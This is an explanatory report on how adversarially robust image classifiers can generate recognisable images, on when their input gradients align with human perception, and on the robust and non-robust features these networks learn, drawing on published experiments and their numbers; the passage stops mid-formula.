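# Robust image classifiers as image generators, and what they reveal about learned features

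## Robust classifiers and how an image is made from one

An image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that takes a picture and returns a label such as "dog" or "container ship". It is trained only to give correct labels, but it can also be used to make pictures. To do this, one chooses a label and adjusts a picture's pixels a little at a time to raise the network's score for that label, leaving the network itself unchanged. With a standard classifier, which is trained only to label ordinary images correctly, the score climbs very high but the picture mostly looks like noise. A robust classifier is trained to keep its label even when a picture is altered, within a small limit, in the way most likely to cause a mistake. With a robust classifier, the same adjustments add recognisable parts of the chosen thing, such as stripes when the label is "zebra".

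*Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019) uses that difference to build a set of tools for generating and editing images. The difference also interests people who want to know what a network has learned, because its millions of weights mean little by themselves, while a picture made by raising a class score shows which patterns raise that score.

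### From pixels to a loss

Santurkar and colleagues used ResNet-50, a common network design, and ran their largest experiments on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. The network's input is a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, for a total of 150,528 numbers. Successive layers transform these numbers, and the second-to-last layer outputs a much shorter vector, called the representation. The final layer then computes one weighted sum of the numbers in this vector for each class. These sums are the class scores, or logits.

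Logits can be any size, positive or negative. The softmax, which Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues (2016) write out in *Improved Techniques for Training GANs*, a paper on image-generating networks, turns them into probabilities:

p(y = j | x) = exp(lⱼ) / Σₖ exp(lₖ)

Suppose the classes dog, cat and frog have logits 2, 1 and 0. Their probabilities are then 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The loss measures how far these probabilities are from the true label. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the correct class's probability, so it is 0.41 if the picture shows a dog and 2.41 if it shows a frog. Adding the same amount to all three logits doesn't change the probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between logits. Raising the frog logit or lowering the others therefore makes "frog" more probable.

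During training, backpropagation works backwards from the loss through the layers to compute how much the loss would change with each weight. It can also continue back to the pixels and compute, for each pixel value, how much the loss (or a class score) would change if that value changed slightly. These numbers make up the input gradient. It has one entry for each pixel value, so one can display it as a picture.

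### Adversarial examples

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues looked for the smallest change r that makes a classifier f give an image x a chosen label l. They minimised ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every pixel value staying between 0 and 1. On ImageNet photographs, the changes were too small to see. An image altered in this way, nearly identical to the original but mislabelled by the classifier, is called an adversarial example.

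Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that these networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples mainly because they are close to linear. If a score is a weighted sum of n inputs, with weights of average size m, then shifting every input by a tiny ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, raises the score by ε·m·n. A 224 × 224 color photograph has 150,528 inputs. Shifting each one by 1/255 of its range, one brightness level in an 8-bit image, therefore changes the score as much as moving about 590 inputs of average weight across their whole range.

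The same reasoning gives a one-step attack that computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and adds ε times its sign to every pixel. On handwritten digits, with ε at a quarter of the pixel range, the attack made one of Goodfellow and colleagues' networks mislabel 89.4% of the test images. Random changes of that size do much less harm because their effects on the score mostly cancel, so training on them gives little protection against the attack. When they trained the same kind of network on digits with random noise of plus or minus ε, it still mislabeled 86.2% of attacked digits. Training on attacked digits reduced the error to 17.9%.

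### How large a change is

Everything that follows depends on limiting how much the image may change, which is commonly done in one of two ways. An ℓ∞ limit caps the largest change to any single value. Under a limit of 8/255, every value in the image may change by up to 8 brightness levels at the same time. An ℓ2 limit caps the straight-line distance between the two images, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. It allows a small change everywhere or a large change in a few places. An ℓ2 limit of 3 permits turning three black pixels white if nothing else changes, since that changes nine values by 1 each.

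Papers use ε for both the limit on changes to an image during training and the limit on changes when making a picture, although the two differ enormously. This report calls them the training budget and the synthesis budget. Santurkar and colleagues list their budgets without giving the pixel scale, which runs from 0 to 1. The same six researchers state the scale in a companion paper with the same ImageNet training settings, *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019). The code for both papers also uses MadryLab's *robustness* package, which keeps pixel values in that range.

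Dividing a budget by the square root of the number of values gives its size per value. That square root is about 388 for a 224 by 224 pixel photograph. The table shows the per-value sizes of the budgets Santurkar and colleagues used. CIFAR-10 is a set of 32 by 32 pixel pictures in ten classes.

| Dataset | Values per image | Training budget (ℓ2) | If spread evenly | Synthesis budget (ℓ2) | If spread evenly |
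|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 0.5 | about 2/255 | 30 | about 138/255 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 3 | about 2/255 | 40 | about 26/255 |

The ImageNet classifier learns to withstand changes of about two brightness levels per value, and image generation then uses changes thirteen times as large. On CIFAR-10 the ratio is sixty, and the largest change allowed is more than half the distance from an all-black image to an all-white one. A change that large may leave little of the starting image.

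### Projected gradient descent

A single step along the gradient is a crude attack, because the gradient changes as the image does. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps instead and recomputes the gradient each time. The code in MadryLab's *Input manipulation with pre-trained models* shows how little there is to it. For an attack under an ℓ2 limit:

1. Start from the original image, or from a random point close to it.
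2. Compute the input gradient of the loss for the true label.
3. Divide the gradient by its own length, multiply by the step size, and add the result to the image. The loss goes up.
4. Measure the total change from the original. If it exceeds the budget, shrink it until it fits. This is the projection.
5. Clip every value to the range from 0 to 1, so that the result is still an image.
6. Go back to step 2, for a fixed number of rounds.

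Under an ℓ∞ limit, step 3 adds the step size times the sign of the gradient, and step 4 clips each value separately. The choice of limit affects what the change looks like, because sign steps move every value with a nonzero gradient by the same amount, while ℓ2 steps move values in proportion to their gradients.

That attack is untargeted, meaning that any wrong label counts as success. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a label and changes the image step by step to lower the loss for that label.

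### Training on the worst change

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and defence into one formula. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the expected loss over images x and labels y small:

minimise over θ: E[ L(θ, x, y) ]

Robust training looks for weights that make the expected worst loss small, where the worst is over all changes δ in an allowed set Δ, such as every change within the training budget:

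minimise over θ: E[ max over δ in Δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Adversarial training alternates between the inner maximum and the outer minimum. First, a PGD attack alters each image in a batch to raise its loss, and then a training step adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images. Santurkar and colleagues used seven PGD steps of size 0.5 per ImageNet photograph. Each PGD step needs its own forward and backward pass through the network, so training takes roughly eight times as much computation as usual.

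Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, and a weak attack would train the network on changes that fall short of the worst case. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks with the one-step attack at larger budgets, the networks overfitted to its few predictable changes and had no resistance to PGD. The evidence for PGD is better. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. A much worse change could still exist in the allowed set, but gradient-based methods seem unlikely to find it.

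Making a classifier robust lowers its accuracy on unaltered photographs. On ImageNet, Engstrom and colleagues measured 76.13% accuracy for a standard ResNet-50 and 57.90% for a robust one. Under a PGD attack with an ℓ2 budget of 3, the standard network's accuracy fell to 0.13% and the robust network's to 35.16%. Robustness is a matter of degree, and this robust network still gets most attacked photographs wrong. On an easier task, sorting photographs into nine broad groups of ImageNet classes such as dogs, birds and insects, the robust network's accuracy under attack was much higher, at 81.91%.

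### Running the attack to make a picture

Making an image takes the targeted attack and changes two settings. The starting point is a seed x₀, which may be a photograph, a sketch or a blurry random image, and the budget is the large one. In the notation of Santurkar and colleagues, the picture for class y is

x = arg min of L(x′, y) over all x′ with ‖x′ − x₀‖₂ ≤ ε

For ImageNet they ran 60 steps of size 1 with ε = 40. They describe this as maximising the class score, but strictly the formula lowers the cross-entropy loss, which also falls when the scores of the other classes fall.

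Nothing in the procedure refers to how images look, and the images it makes with a standard classifier don't resemble their target classes. In *A Note on the Inception Score*, Barratt and Sharma (2018) ran a similar procedure on Inception v3, a standard ImageNet classifier. For one class after another, they started with random pixels and took 100 sign steps of size 0.001 towards that class. No value could move by more than 0.1, so the pictures remained noise, but the network assigned them to their target classes with near certainty.

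Santurkar and colleagues report that with robust classifiers, by contrast, photographs pushed towards another class come to resemble members of that class. Engstrom and colleagues compared standard and robust networks directly, changing images to raise single components of the representation instead of class scores. The standard network produced patterns that people could not recognise and that often looked much like the seed. With the robust network, raising the same component produced the same recognisable concept from different seeds, including random noise. Their limit on the size of the change was 1,000, well above the distance of 388 between an all-black and an all-white image, so in effect only clipping to valid pixel values limited the changes.

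If small changes to an image cannot move a classifier's output much, then moving the output a long way requires a change large enough to see. But a large change could also be a meaningless pattern, so we need a separate explanation for why it looks like a zebra.

Earlier researchers had made class images from standard networks, but they used more than the class score. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) maximised a class score minus a penalty on the squared size of the image, and later researchers added random shifts, smoothing or a separately trained model of natural images. These additions make it hard to tell how much of the image comes from the classifier, so Engstrom and colleagues count it as an advantage that robust networks don't need them.

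### Two measures of generated images

Researchers usually summarise the quality of generated images with one or both of two numbers. Salimans and colleagues introduced the Inception Score (IS) as a substitute for human judges. It runs every generated image through an Inception network and compares the class probabilities for that image, p(y|x), with the average over all generated images, p(y):

IS = exp( E[ KL( p(y|x) ‖ p(y) ) ] )

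KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The score is high when the network is confident about each image and the images cover many classes. With 1,000 classes, the score ranges from 1 to 1,000.

Real images appear nowhere in that formula. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017) proposed the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) to fix this, in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*. It takes the activations of a late layer of Inception v3 and computes their mean m and covariance C over the generated images, and the same quantities m′ and C′ over real ones:

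FID = ‖m − m′‖² + Tr( C + C′ − 2(CC′)^½ )

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A lower FID is better, and 0 means the two sets have the same mean and covariance. Heusel and colleagues damaged photographs of faces step by step with noise, blur, black rectangles and swirls. FID rose steadily with the damage, while IS fluctuated, stayed flat or moved in the wrong direction.

IS calls for particular caution with pictures made from a classifier. Barratt and Sharma's noise images scored 986 out of 1,000, though this is an extreme case because they had adjusted the images against the same network that computes the score. Adversarial examples made for one network often fool others too, so a picture made by raising one classifier's score may get a confident label from Inception for reasons that have little to do with how it looks.

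## When a classifier's input gradients look meaningful to people

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, plotted the input gradients of standard and adversarially trained networks as pictures. They used MNIST (small grey images of handwritten digits), CIFAR-10, and ImageNet animals sorted into broad groups. They clipped extreme values and rescaled the rest for display, but did not otherwise alter the gradients. The standard networks' gradients looked like static, while those of the adversarially trained networks followed the edges of the animal or digit.

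They then ran PGD from a test image to find the image with the highest loss within a budget far larger than the training budget (an ℓ2 distance of 40 instead of 1 on the ImageNet groups, and 4.7 instead of 0.314 on CIFAR-10). The attack was untargeted, so it did not specify what the image should turn into. Standard networks produced what looked like noisy copies of the starting image, while robust networks often produced images that looked like members of another class. Blending the starting image with one of these robust-network results gave a plausible series of in-between pictures. Tsipras and colleagues called their work on gradients exploratory, and its evidence is a set of pictures that readers judge by eye.

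A made-up task in the same paper suggests why the two kinds of network might depend on different parts of an image. The label is +1 or −1. One input, x₁, equals the label 95% of the time. Each of 10,000 other inputs is the label times 0.03, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Each of these weak inputs is nearly useless alone, but averaging them cancels most of the noise, and the sign of the average matches the label 99.9% of the time. A standard classifier will therefore rely on the average. An attacker can reverse the average's relationship to the label by shifting every weak input by 0.06, but a shift that small cannot change the sign of x₁. A classifier that uses only x₁ is therefore right 95% of the time with or without the attack. Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with 99% accuracy on this task without the attack has at most 19% accuracy under it.

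In a linear classifier, the input gradient of the score is the list of weights, so the effect of adversarial training on it is easy to see. When Tsipras and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell fives from sevens, the standard one gave weight even to pixels that barely correlate with the label. The adversarially trained one gave no weight to pixels whose correlation fell below a threshold, which was set by the size of the perturbations allowed in training. This explains why the gradients of adversarially trained classifiers look less noisy, but not why recognisable animals appear when one follows a deep network's gradients.

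### Highlighting, following and averaging

People use "perceptually aligned gradients" for several observations that need separate evidence. One is that the gradient at an image, plotted as a map, highlights the parts that matter for the class. Another is that taking many steps along the gradient produces an image of the class. A third is that some networks give much sharper maps than others under SmoothGrad, a method that averages the gradients at many noisy copies of an image.

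A map can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, a map that traces every outline in a photograph may be no help in turning a dog into a cat. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, note that the property has no agreed numerical measure. They use the second test, which a network passes if a large targeted attack adds features of the target class. Sharpness is the weakest evidence of the three. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, recall earlier experiments in which researchers randomised a network's weights or the training labels. Several popular methods for making cleaner maps still gave the same maps, so those maps can't reveal much about the network.

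### Whether the gradients mark what the network uses

Shah and colleagues tested the first claim without relying on human judgment. They ranked each image's pixels by the size of the gradient of the predicted class's score. They then made two new datasets, one with only the top k percent of each image's pixels and one with only the bottom k percent, leaving the rest blank. They trained a new network on each dataset and subtracted the bottom-pixel accuracy from the top-pixel accuracy. The difference should be positive if large gradients mark informative pixels, and it is zero on average for a random ranking.

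On CIFAR-10 and a ten-group version of ImageNet, standard ResNets scored below zero whenever fewer than 40% of the pixels remained, meaning that the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful to the fresh network than those with the largest. Adversarially trained ResNets scored above zero, and larger training budgets widened the gap. However, small standard networks trained on photographs of house numbers also scored above zero, though below their robust counterparts.

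Shah and colleagues point out a weakness in this test. It shows which pixels are informative to a new network, but with real photographs nobody knows which ones the original network relied on. So they built BlockMNIST, a dataset in which the answer is known. Each image stacks two blocks in random order. One holds a handwritten 0 or 1, which decides the class, and the other holds a square with diagonal lines, which is the same for both classes. Standard and robust networks both reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking the square changed almost none of their predictions, so both relied on the digit. The robust networks' gradients highlighted only the digit, but the standard networks' gradients highlighted the square as well.

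Shah and colleagues attribute this to feature leakage, in which the gradient at one image also marks places where the digit sits in other images. When they fixed the digit at the top of every image, the standard networks' gradients highlighted only the digit. They also proved a version of this for a simplified task and an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer. In that setting, a classifier that separates the classes as widely as possible can have a gradient of equal size at every position where the signal might appear and zero elsewhere.

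This helps the case for robust networks, whose gradients are better guides to the features they use. It also means that noisy-looking gradients are poor evidence that a standard network bases its decisions on noise, though people often read them that way. The gradients of the standard BlockMNIST networks highlighted the square even though the networks ignored it.

### Robustness from random noise

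All the robust networks so far came from adversarial training, so the effect might have been a quirk of that method. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, tried another way to get a robust classifier, called randomised smoothing. It takes an ordinary network f, adds random Gaussian noise to the image many times, and averages the network's outputs:

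f̂(x) = E[ f(x + η) ], where each value of η is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation σ

A small change to x barely alters the collection of noisy images, so it barely alters the average. One can turn this into a guarantee. If the two highest averaged probabilities are p₁ and p₂, the label can't change under any ℓ2 change smaller than

(σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂) )

Here Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the guaranteed distance is 0.64. A change of that size, spread evenly over a 224 by 224 photograph, alters each value by less than half a brightness level. Nobody can compute the average exactly, so one estimates it from samples, and the guarantee holds with high probability. Adversarial training offers no such guarantee for large networks.

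Kaur and colleagues used a base ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet photographs with added Gaussian noise, but without adversarial attacks. To make an image of class t, they searched within an ℓ2 distance of 40 from the seed for the image with the highest average logit for t. At each of 300 steps, they added 20 noise patterns separately to the current image, computed the gradient of the logit at each noisy copy, and moved 0.7 along the average gradient. SmoothGrad would plot this same average for the base network, so a smoothed classifier's averaged map also gives the direction of synthesis.

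The pictures showed recognisable features of the target class, much like those from an adversarially trained network, while a standard network again produced noise. They often lacked coherence; for example, a synthesised solar dish consisted of several overlapping dishes. With the noise level σ set to 1, PGD tended to produce one instance of the object, while at σ = 0.25 it scattered features across the picture. Maximising the logit gave better pictures than minimising the cross-entropy loss, which Santurkar and colleagues had used. Adding adversarial training to the smoothed network made little visible difference.

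The smoothed classifier differs from the standard network in both its noisy training and its averaged gradients, so comparing the two can't separate these effects. Kaur and colleagues found that using one noise pattern per step instead of 20 gave only slightly less developed images, but the 300 steps still average over 300 patterns. The result therefore shows that adversarial training isn't necessary, but not how much the noisy training contributes. *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) gives some reason to think the noisy training matters, because it derives a gradient-alignment term from the loss on noisy images.

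*Adversarially robust segmentation models learn perceptually-aligned gradients* (2022) reports the same effect in networks that label every pixel of an image rather than the image as a whole, again after adversarial training but not after standard training.

More robustness doesn't always bring more alignment. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) compared networks' input gradients with the score of the data distribution, which is the direction in pixel space in which an image becomes more probable. As robustness increased, the gradients became more similar to the score up to a point, then less similar. On small ImageNet pictures, the most robust networks had lost accuracy as well as alignment. The paper's explanation is that alignment depends on whether a network resists changes that lead away from natural images or changes that stay among them. Robustness alone can't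 be sufficient, because a classifier that answers "dog" to everything never changes its label, yet its gradients are zero everywhere.

### Training the gradients directly

Robust networks tend to have aligned gradients, but does giving a network aligned gradients make it robust? *What it Thinks is Important is Important* (2019) studied input gradients as a way to transfer robustness from one network to another. Copying gradients from a robust network would not answer the question, however, because any resulting robustness may come from the first network's adversarial training, as Ganz and colleagues point out.

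Ganz and colleagues therefore trained networks on unaltered images with an extra term in the loss. For an image x with label y, and a target gradient g(x, c) for every class c, they minimised

L = cross-entropy( f(x), y ) + λ · Σ over c of [ 1 − cos( ∇ₓ f(x)_c , g(x, c) ) ]

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way, whatever their lengths, so the extra term rewards only the right direction. The number λ sets the term's weight.

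The hard part is finding the target gradients. Three of the four sources are crude. Each picks an image r to represent class c and sets g = r − x, the direction from the current image x to r. The image r is either an arbitrary training image of the class, the average of all the class's training images, or the one nearest to x in a limited sample of them.

The fourth source is a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise step by step. It estimates the score at a given noise level, and a version that also receives the class label estimates the score for images of that class alone. By Bayes' rule, the difference between the two is the gradient that an ideal classifier's log-probability would have:

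∇ log p(c | x) = ∇ log p(x | c) − ∇ log p(x)

Ganz and colleagues used a middle level of noise. With little noise, the two scores are almost identical and their difference means nothing to a viewer, while with a lot of noise the difference has little to do with the particular image.

They first checked that large targeted attacks on the trained networks produced recognisable changes, then measured robustness with AutoAttack, a standard set of four strong attacks. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a small ResNet and for a vision transformer, a network that splits an image into patches and relates them to one another. The attack budget is 0.5 in ℓ2 and 8/255 in ℓ∞.

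| Training | ResNet-18, unaltered | ResNet-18, ℓ2 attack | ResNet-18, ℓ∞ attack | Transformer, unaltered | Transformer, ℓ2 attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 80.51% | 0.87% |
| Targets from one image per class | 79.46% | 46.63% | 13.50% | 78.06% | 15.47% |
| Targets from class average | 81.41% | 47.25% | 11.24% | 78.98% | 13.73% |
| Targets from nearest image | 80.65% | 42.12% | 7.51% | 79.00% | 13.91% |
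| Targets from diffusion model | 78.56% | 55.39% | 23.97% | 85.75% | 61.02% |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 | 86.79% | 60.82% | 19.63% | 72.81% | 42.99% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ | 82.49% | 56.57% | 37.59% | 62.20% | 42.80% |

Every kind of target made the networks much harder to fool than standard training did. On the ResNet, the diffusion targets came close to adversarial training under the ℓ2 attack, and on the transformer they beat it by 18 points. Part of that gap arises because adversarial training works poorly on transformers trained from scratch on a small dataset. Raising λ made the gradients look more aligned and the networks more robust. The extra term also helped adversarially trained networks, but by less, raising accuracy under the ℓ2 attack from 60.82% to 61.73%.

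It is less clear that the networks became robust because their gradients look right to people. At a middle noise level, the formula for the diffusion targets describes the ideal classifier of noisy images. Kaur and colleagues' work gives reason to expect such a classifier to be robust, so these targets may have reintroduced some of the circularity that Ganz and colleagues wanted to avoid. The crude targets avoid that problem, but they use the direction r − x, which is the gradient of −½‖x − r‖². A network that matched it exactly would score an image by its distance from a fixed picture r, and small changes to the image hardly affect that distance, whatever the picture looks like. A fair test would need targets that are just as smooth but mean nothing to people.

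### Making the gradients small

In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) targeted the size of the gradient rather than its appearance. They added to the usual loss a penalty on the sum of the absolute values of the loss gradient, measured on unaltered ImageNet photographs. Under the linear approximation used in the one-step attack, an ℓ∞ change of ε can raise the loss by roughly ε times that sum, so the penalty approximates adversarial training without running any attack.

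Earlier attempts at this had fallen well short of adversarial training. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues traced much of the failure to the ReLU, a common building block of networks that outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. Its slope jumps at zero, which makes a penalty on slopes hard to minimise. When they replaced the ReLUs in a ResNet-50 with a smooth alternative, accuracy under attack rose from 6.82% to 30.00%. Modern transformers already use smooth functions. On a Swin transformer, a widely used vision transformer, they got these results with AutoAttack at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255:

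| Training | Unaltered | Under attack | Correlation of class-score gradient with edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.19% | 0.00% | −0.45 |
| Small gradients | 77.78% | 51.58% | +0.56 |
| Adversarial | 77.20% | 56.12% | +0.56 |
| Gradients matched to edges | 76.80% | 35.02% | +0.61 |

The small-gradient network reached 92% of the adversarially trained network's accuracy under attack with about 60% of the computation. Its gradients also resembled both the input image and the adversarially trained network's gradients, although its loss had no term for how gradients look. This supports the view that gradients resemble the input as a by-product of the network resisting small changes to it.

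The last row is their evidence for the opposite direction. For that network, they dropped the penalty on size and rewarded class-score gradients that concentrate on the edges in the photograph. Accuracy under attack rose from 0% to 35.02%, and they take this as significant evidence that perceptual similarity directly causes robustness. That seems too strong, because a photograph's edges are the same for every class, and a network can therefore score well on this measure without its gradients showing anything about the class. The edge-trained network also matches edges better than the adversarially trained one but is much easier to fool. Where gradients fall on an image is clearly related to robustness, but it is a poor measure of how robust a network is.

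### Recognisable attacks on a weak defence

In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) proposed the "Interpretability-Robustness Hypothesis", which says that if attacks on a model typically look interpretable to people, the model will also be robust. To support it, they built a classifier that makes copies of each image at four resolutions, adds noise, small shifts and slight changes of contrast and colour, and classifies all the copies together. The classifier also takes class scores from several layers of the network and combines them with a rule called CrossMax, which ignores the highest scores for each class so that a misleadingly high score from one layer can't determine the result.

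Targeted attacks on this classifier, with no limit on how much they could change the image, produced recognisable images of the target classes. Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, under AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The classifier matched or beat the best adversarially trained networks without adversarial training.

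Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the classifier with the released code and measured accuracies of 62% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack. An attack they designed for this defence reduced those accuracies to 11% and 14%. While searching for adversarial images, they replaced CrossMax with a plain average, averaged each gradient over many random draws of the noise, and took more steps. They then tested the images on the full classifier. The randomness and CrossMax had made the loss so jagged that ordinary gradient steps got stuck, a problem known as gradient masking.

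The first version of the re-evaluation had a bug that allowed changes larger than the budget. Fort found the bug, and the figures here come from the corrected version. The larger models behind some of the highest original figures were not public, so Zhang and colleagues attacked a somewhat weaker version. Even with these caveats, the original claim looks unlikely to hold. Zhang and colleagues also cite an earlier defence, ME-Net, that had interpretable gradients but turned out to be only weakly robust.

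The attacks can look good even though the classifier is easy to fool, because a synthesised picture shows only where one long search ended. Robustness depends on whether any small change fools the classifier, including changes the search never came near. The search method can also make the picture look meaningful. Fort and Lakshminarayanan found that building a change as a sum of changes at several resolutions makes it recognisable, even against standard CLIP models, which match images with text. Zhang and colleagues found that some of the small changes that broke the defence resembled the new class and others did not.

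So a network can have aligned gradients, in the sense that they produce recognisable images, with little robustness. Standard networks usually score zero, however, and 11% is in the range that Ganz and colleagues got from their crude targets at the same budget. They also used AutoAttack, but their networks contain neither random noise nor CrossMax, so there is less reason to expect their figures to collapse in a similar way.

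Adversarially trained networks remain the usual source of aligned gradients. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026), for example, uses them to define distances between images. But a network can have recognisable gradients even if the images it confidently assigns to a class differ greatly from natural ones. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) considered all the images that a network confidently assigns to a class, and compared the main directions in which they vary with those in which natural images vary. The overlap was no better than chance for standard networks and only slightly better for the most robust ones.

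## What robust training changes in the features a classifier uses

Input gradients reveal little about what a network computes on the way to a class score. Each score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the representation, so those numbers are the features the classifier uses to decide. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that standard networks are easy to fool because they use patterns that predict the label but that people can't see and an attacker can easily reverse. On this view, adversarial training stops a network from relying on such patterns.

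### Useful, robust and non-robust features

With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. A feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful, or robust for short, if it still tends to agree after the worst allowed change δ to each image:

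E[ min over δ in Δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A non-robust feature is useful on ordinary images, but an attacker can alter the images so that the feature correlates negatively with the correct class and becomes evidence for the wrong one.

The made-up task from Tsipras and colleagues, with one strong input and 10,000 weak ones, contains a feature of each type. The strong input has a usefulness of 0.90, and the rescaled average of the weak inputs has a usefulness of 0.95. Under the attack described earlier, which shifts inputs by 0.06, these figures drop to 0.84 and −0.95.

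For a feature that is a weighted sum of pixels with weights a, Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, split the usefulness under attack into two terms:

E[ y · f(x) ] − ε · ‖a‖\* / ‖a‖\_Σ

Here ‖a‖\* is how far a change of size 1 can move the weighted sum, and ‖a‖\_Σ is how much the sum varies across natural images. A feature is therefore fragile when natural images barely vary along it. Goh computed both terms for the main directions in which CIFAR-10 pictures of frogs and trucks vary. Fine-grained directions were less robust and less useful than coarse ones, and no single direction was useful but fragile. But adding up many weak, fragile directions produced a useful non-robust feature, as in the made-up task.

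The definition of a useful non-robust feature is flawed because a mixture of a robust, useful feature and a fragile feature that predicts nothing can meet it. The definition alone therefore can't show that networks use fragile patterns with real predictive value. The evidence for that comes from experiments.

### Rebuilding the training set

Ilyas and colleagues first tried to make a training set that contains only the features a robust network uses:

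1. Train a network adversarially, and let g(x) be its representation of an image x.
2. For each training image x with label y, pick another training image x₀ at random, ignoring its label.
3. Change x₀ step by step into an image x′ that minimises ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖₂, with no limit except that pixel values must stay valid.
4. Add x′ to the new dataset with the label y.

The new image has nearly the same robust features as x. The rest of it comes from x₀, which is unrelated to the label. As a control, they repeated the procedure with a standard network in step 1 and called the result the non-robust dataset. They then trained new networks on each dataset in the standard way, without attacks, and tested them on ordinary CIFAR-10 images.

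| Training | Unaltered | ℓ2 attack, 0.25 | ℓ2 attack, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Standard, non-robust dataset | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Standard, robust dataset | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |

Standard training on the robust dataset produced a considerably robust network, so vulnerability depends on the data as well as the training method. But this network was far less robust than the adversarially trained one, partly because the rebuilt images differ from ordinary ones. In a version that started from noise instead of other photographs, accuracy under the weaker attack was 62.49% on unseen rebuilt images and 48.27% on ordinary images.

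The images in the non-robust dataset mostly look like x₀, so their labels look random to a person, yet a network trained on them gets 87.68% of ordinary test images right.

A second experiment made the point more directly. Ilyas and colleagues took a standard network and ran a small targeted attack on every training image, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and 3 on nine broad groups of ImageNet animals. They then labelled each altered image with the attack's target class. In one version the target was random. In the other it was always the next class in a fixed list, so that every picture labelled "deer" looks like a cat. New networks trained on these sets had the following accuracy on ordinary, correctly labelled test images:

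| Training set | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet groups |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Attacked, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Attacked, shifted labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

With shifted labels, a network that learned only from what people can see in the training images would misclassify ordinary test images. But the CIFAR-10 network gave these images their true label 43.7% of the time and the shifted label only 16.2% of the time. When the attacks targeted a robust network instead, these figures became 5.8% and 65.5%. A small attack can't add much of what a robust network uses to recognize another class, so the new network learned from what was visible.

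This also suggests why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on a shifted-label set made by attacking a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that learned most from this set, as one would expect if those designs pick up the same fragile patterns as the ResNet-50.

### Other readings of the mislabelled images

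The online journal Distill published six comments on these experiments, with replies. In *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) report that two initially sceptical commenters, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, reimplemented the mislabelling experiment and obtained the same effect, so the disagreement is about what the effect means.

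The attack might add a faint trace of an ordinary, robust feature. If the target is "plane", for instance, it might make the picture slightly bluer. With random labels, robust features start out unrelated to the new label, so a network could learn from even a faint trace. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, tested this with a linear classifier that could use only ten robust features. Trained on the random-label set, it reached 23.5% accuracy on ordinary test images, where guessing gives 10%. Trained on the shifted-label set, it reached 6.81%. Robust features therefore explain some of the random-label result but not the shifted-label result, which makes the shifted-label result more reliable.

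Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial examples contain no useful pattern at all. The method changes an image x with true label y to minimise

L(f, x, t) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x, y)

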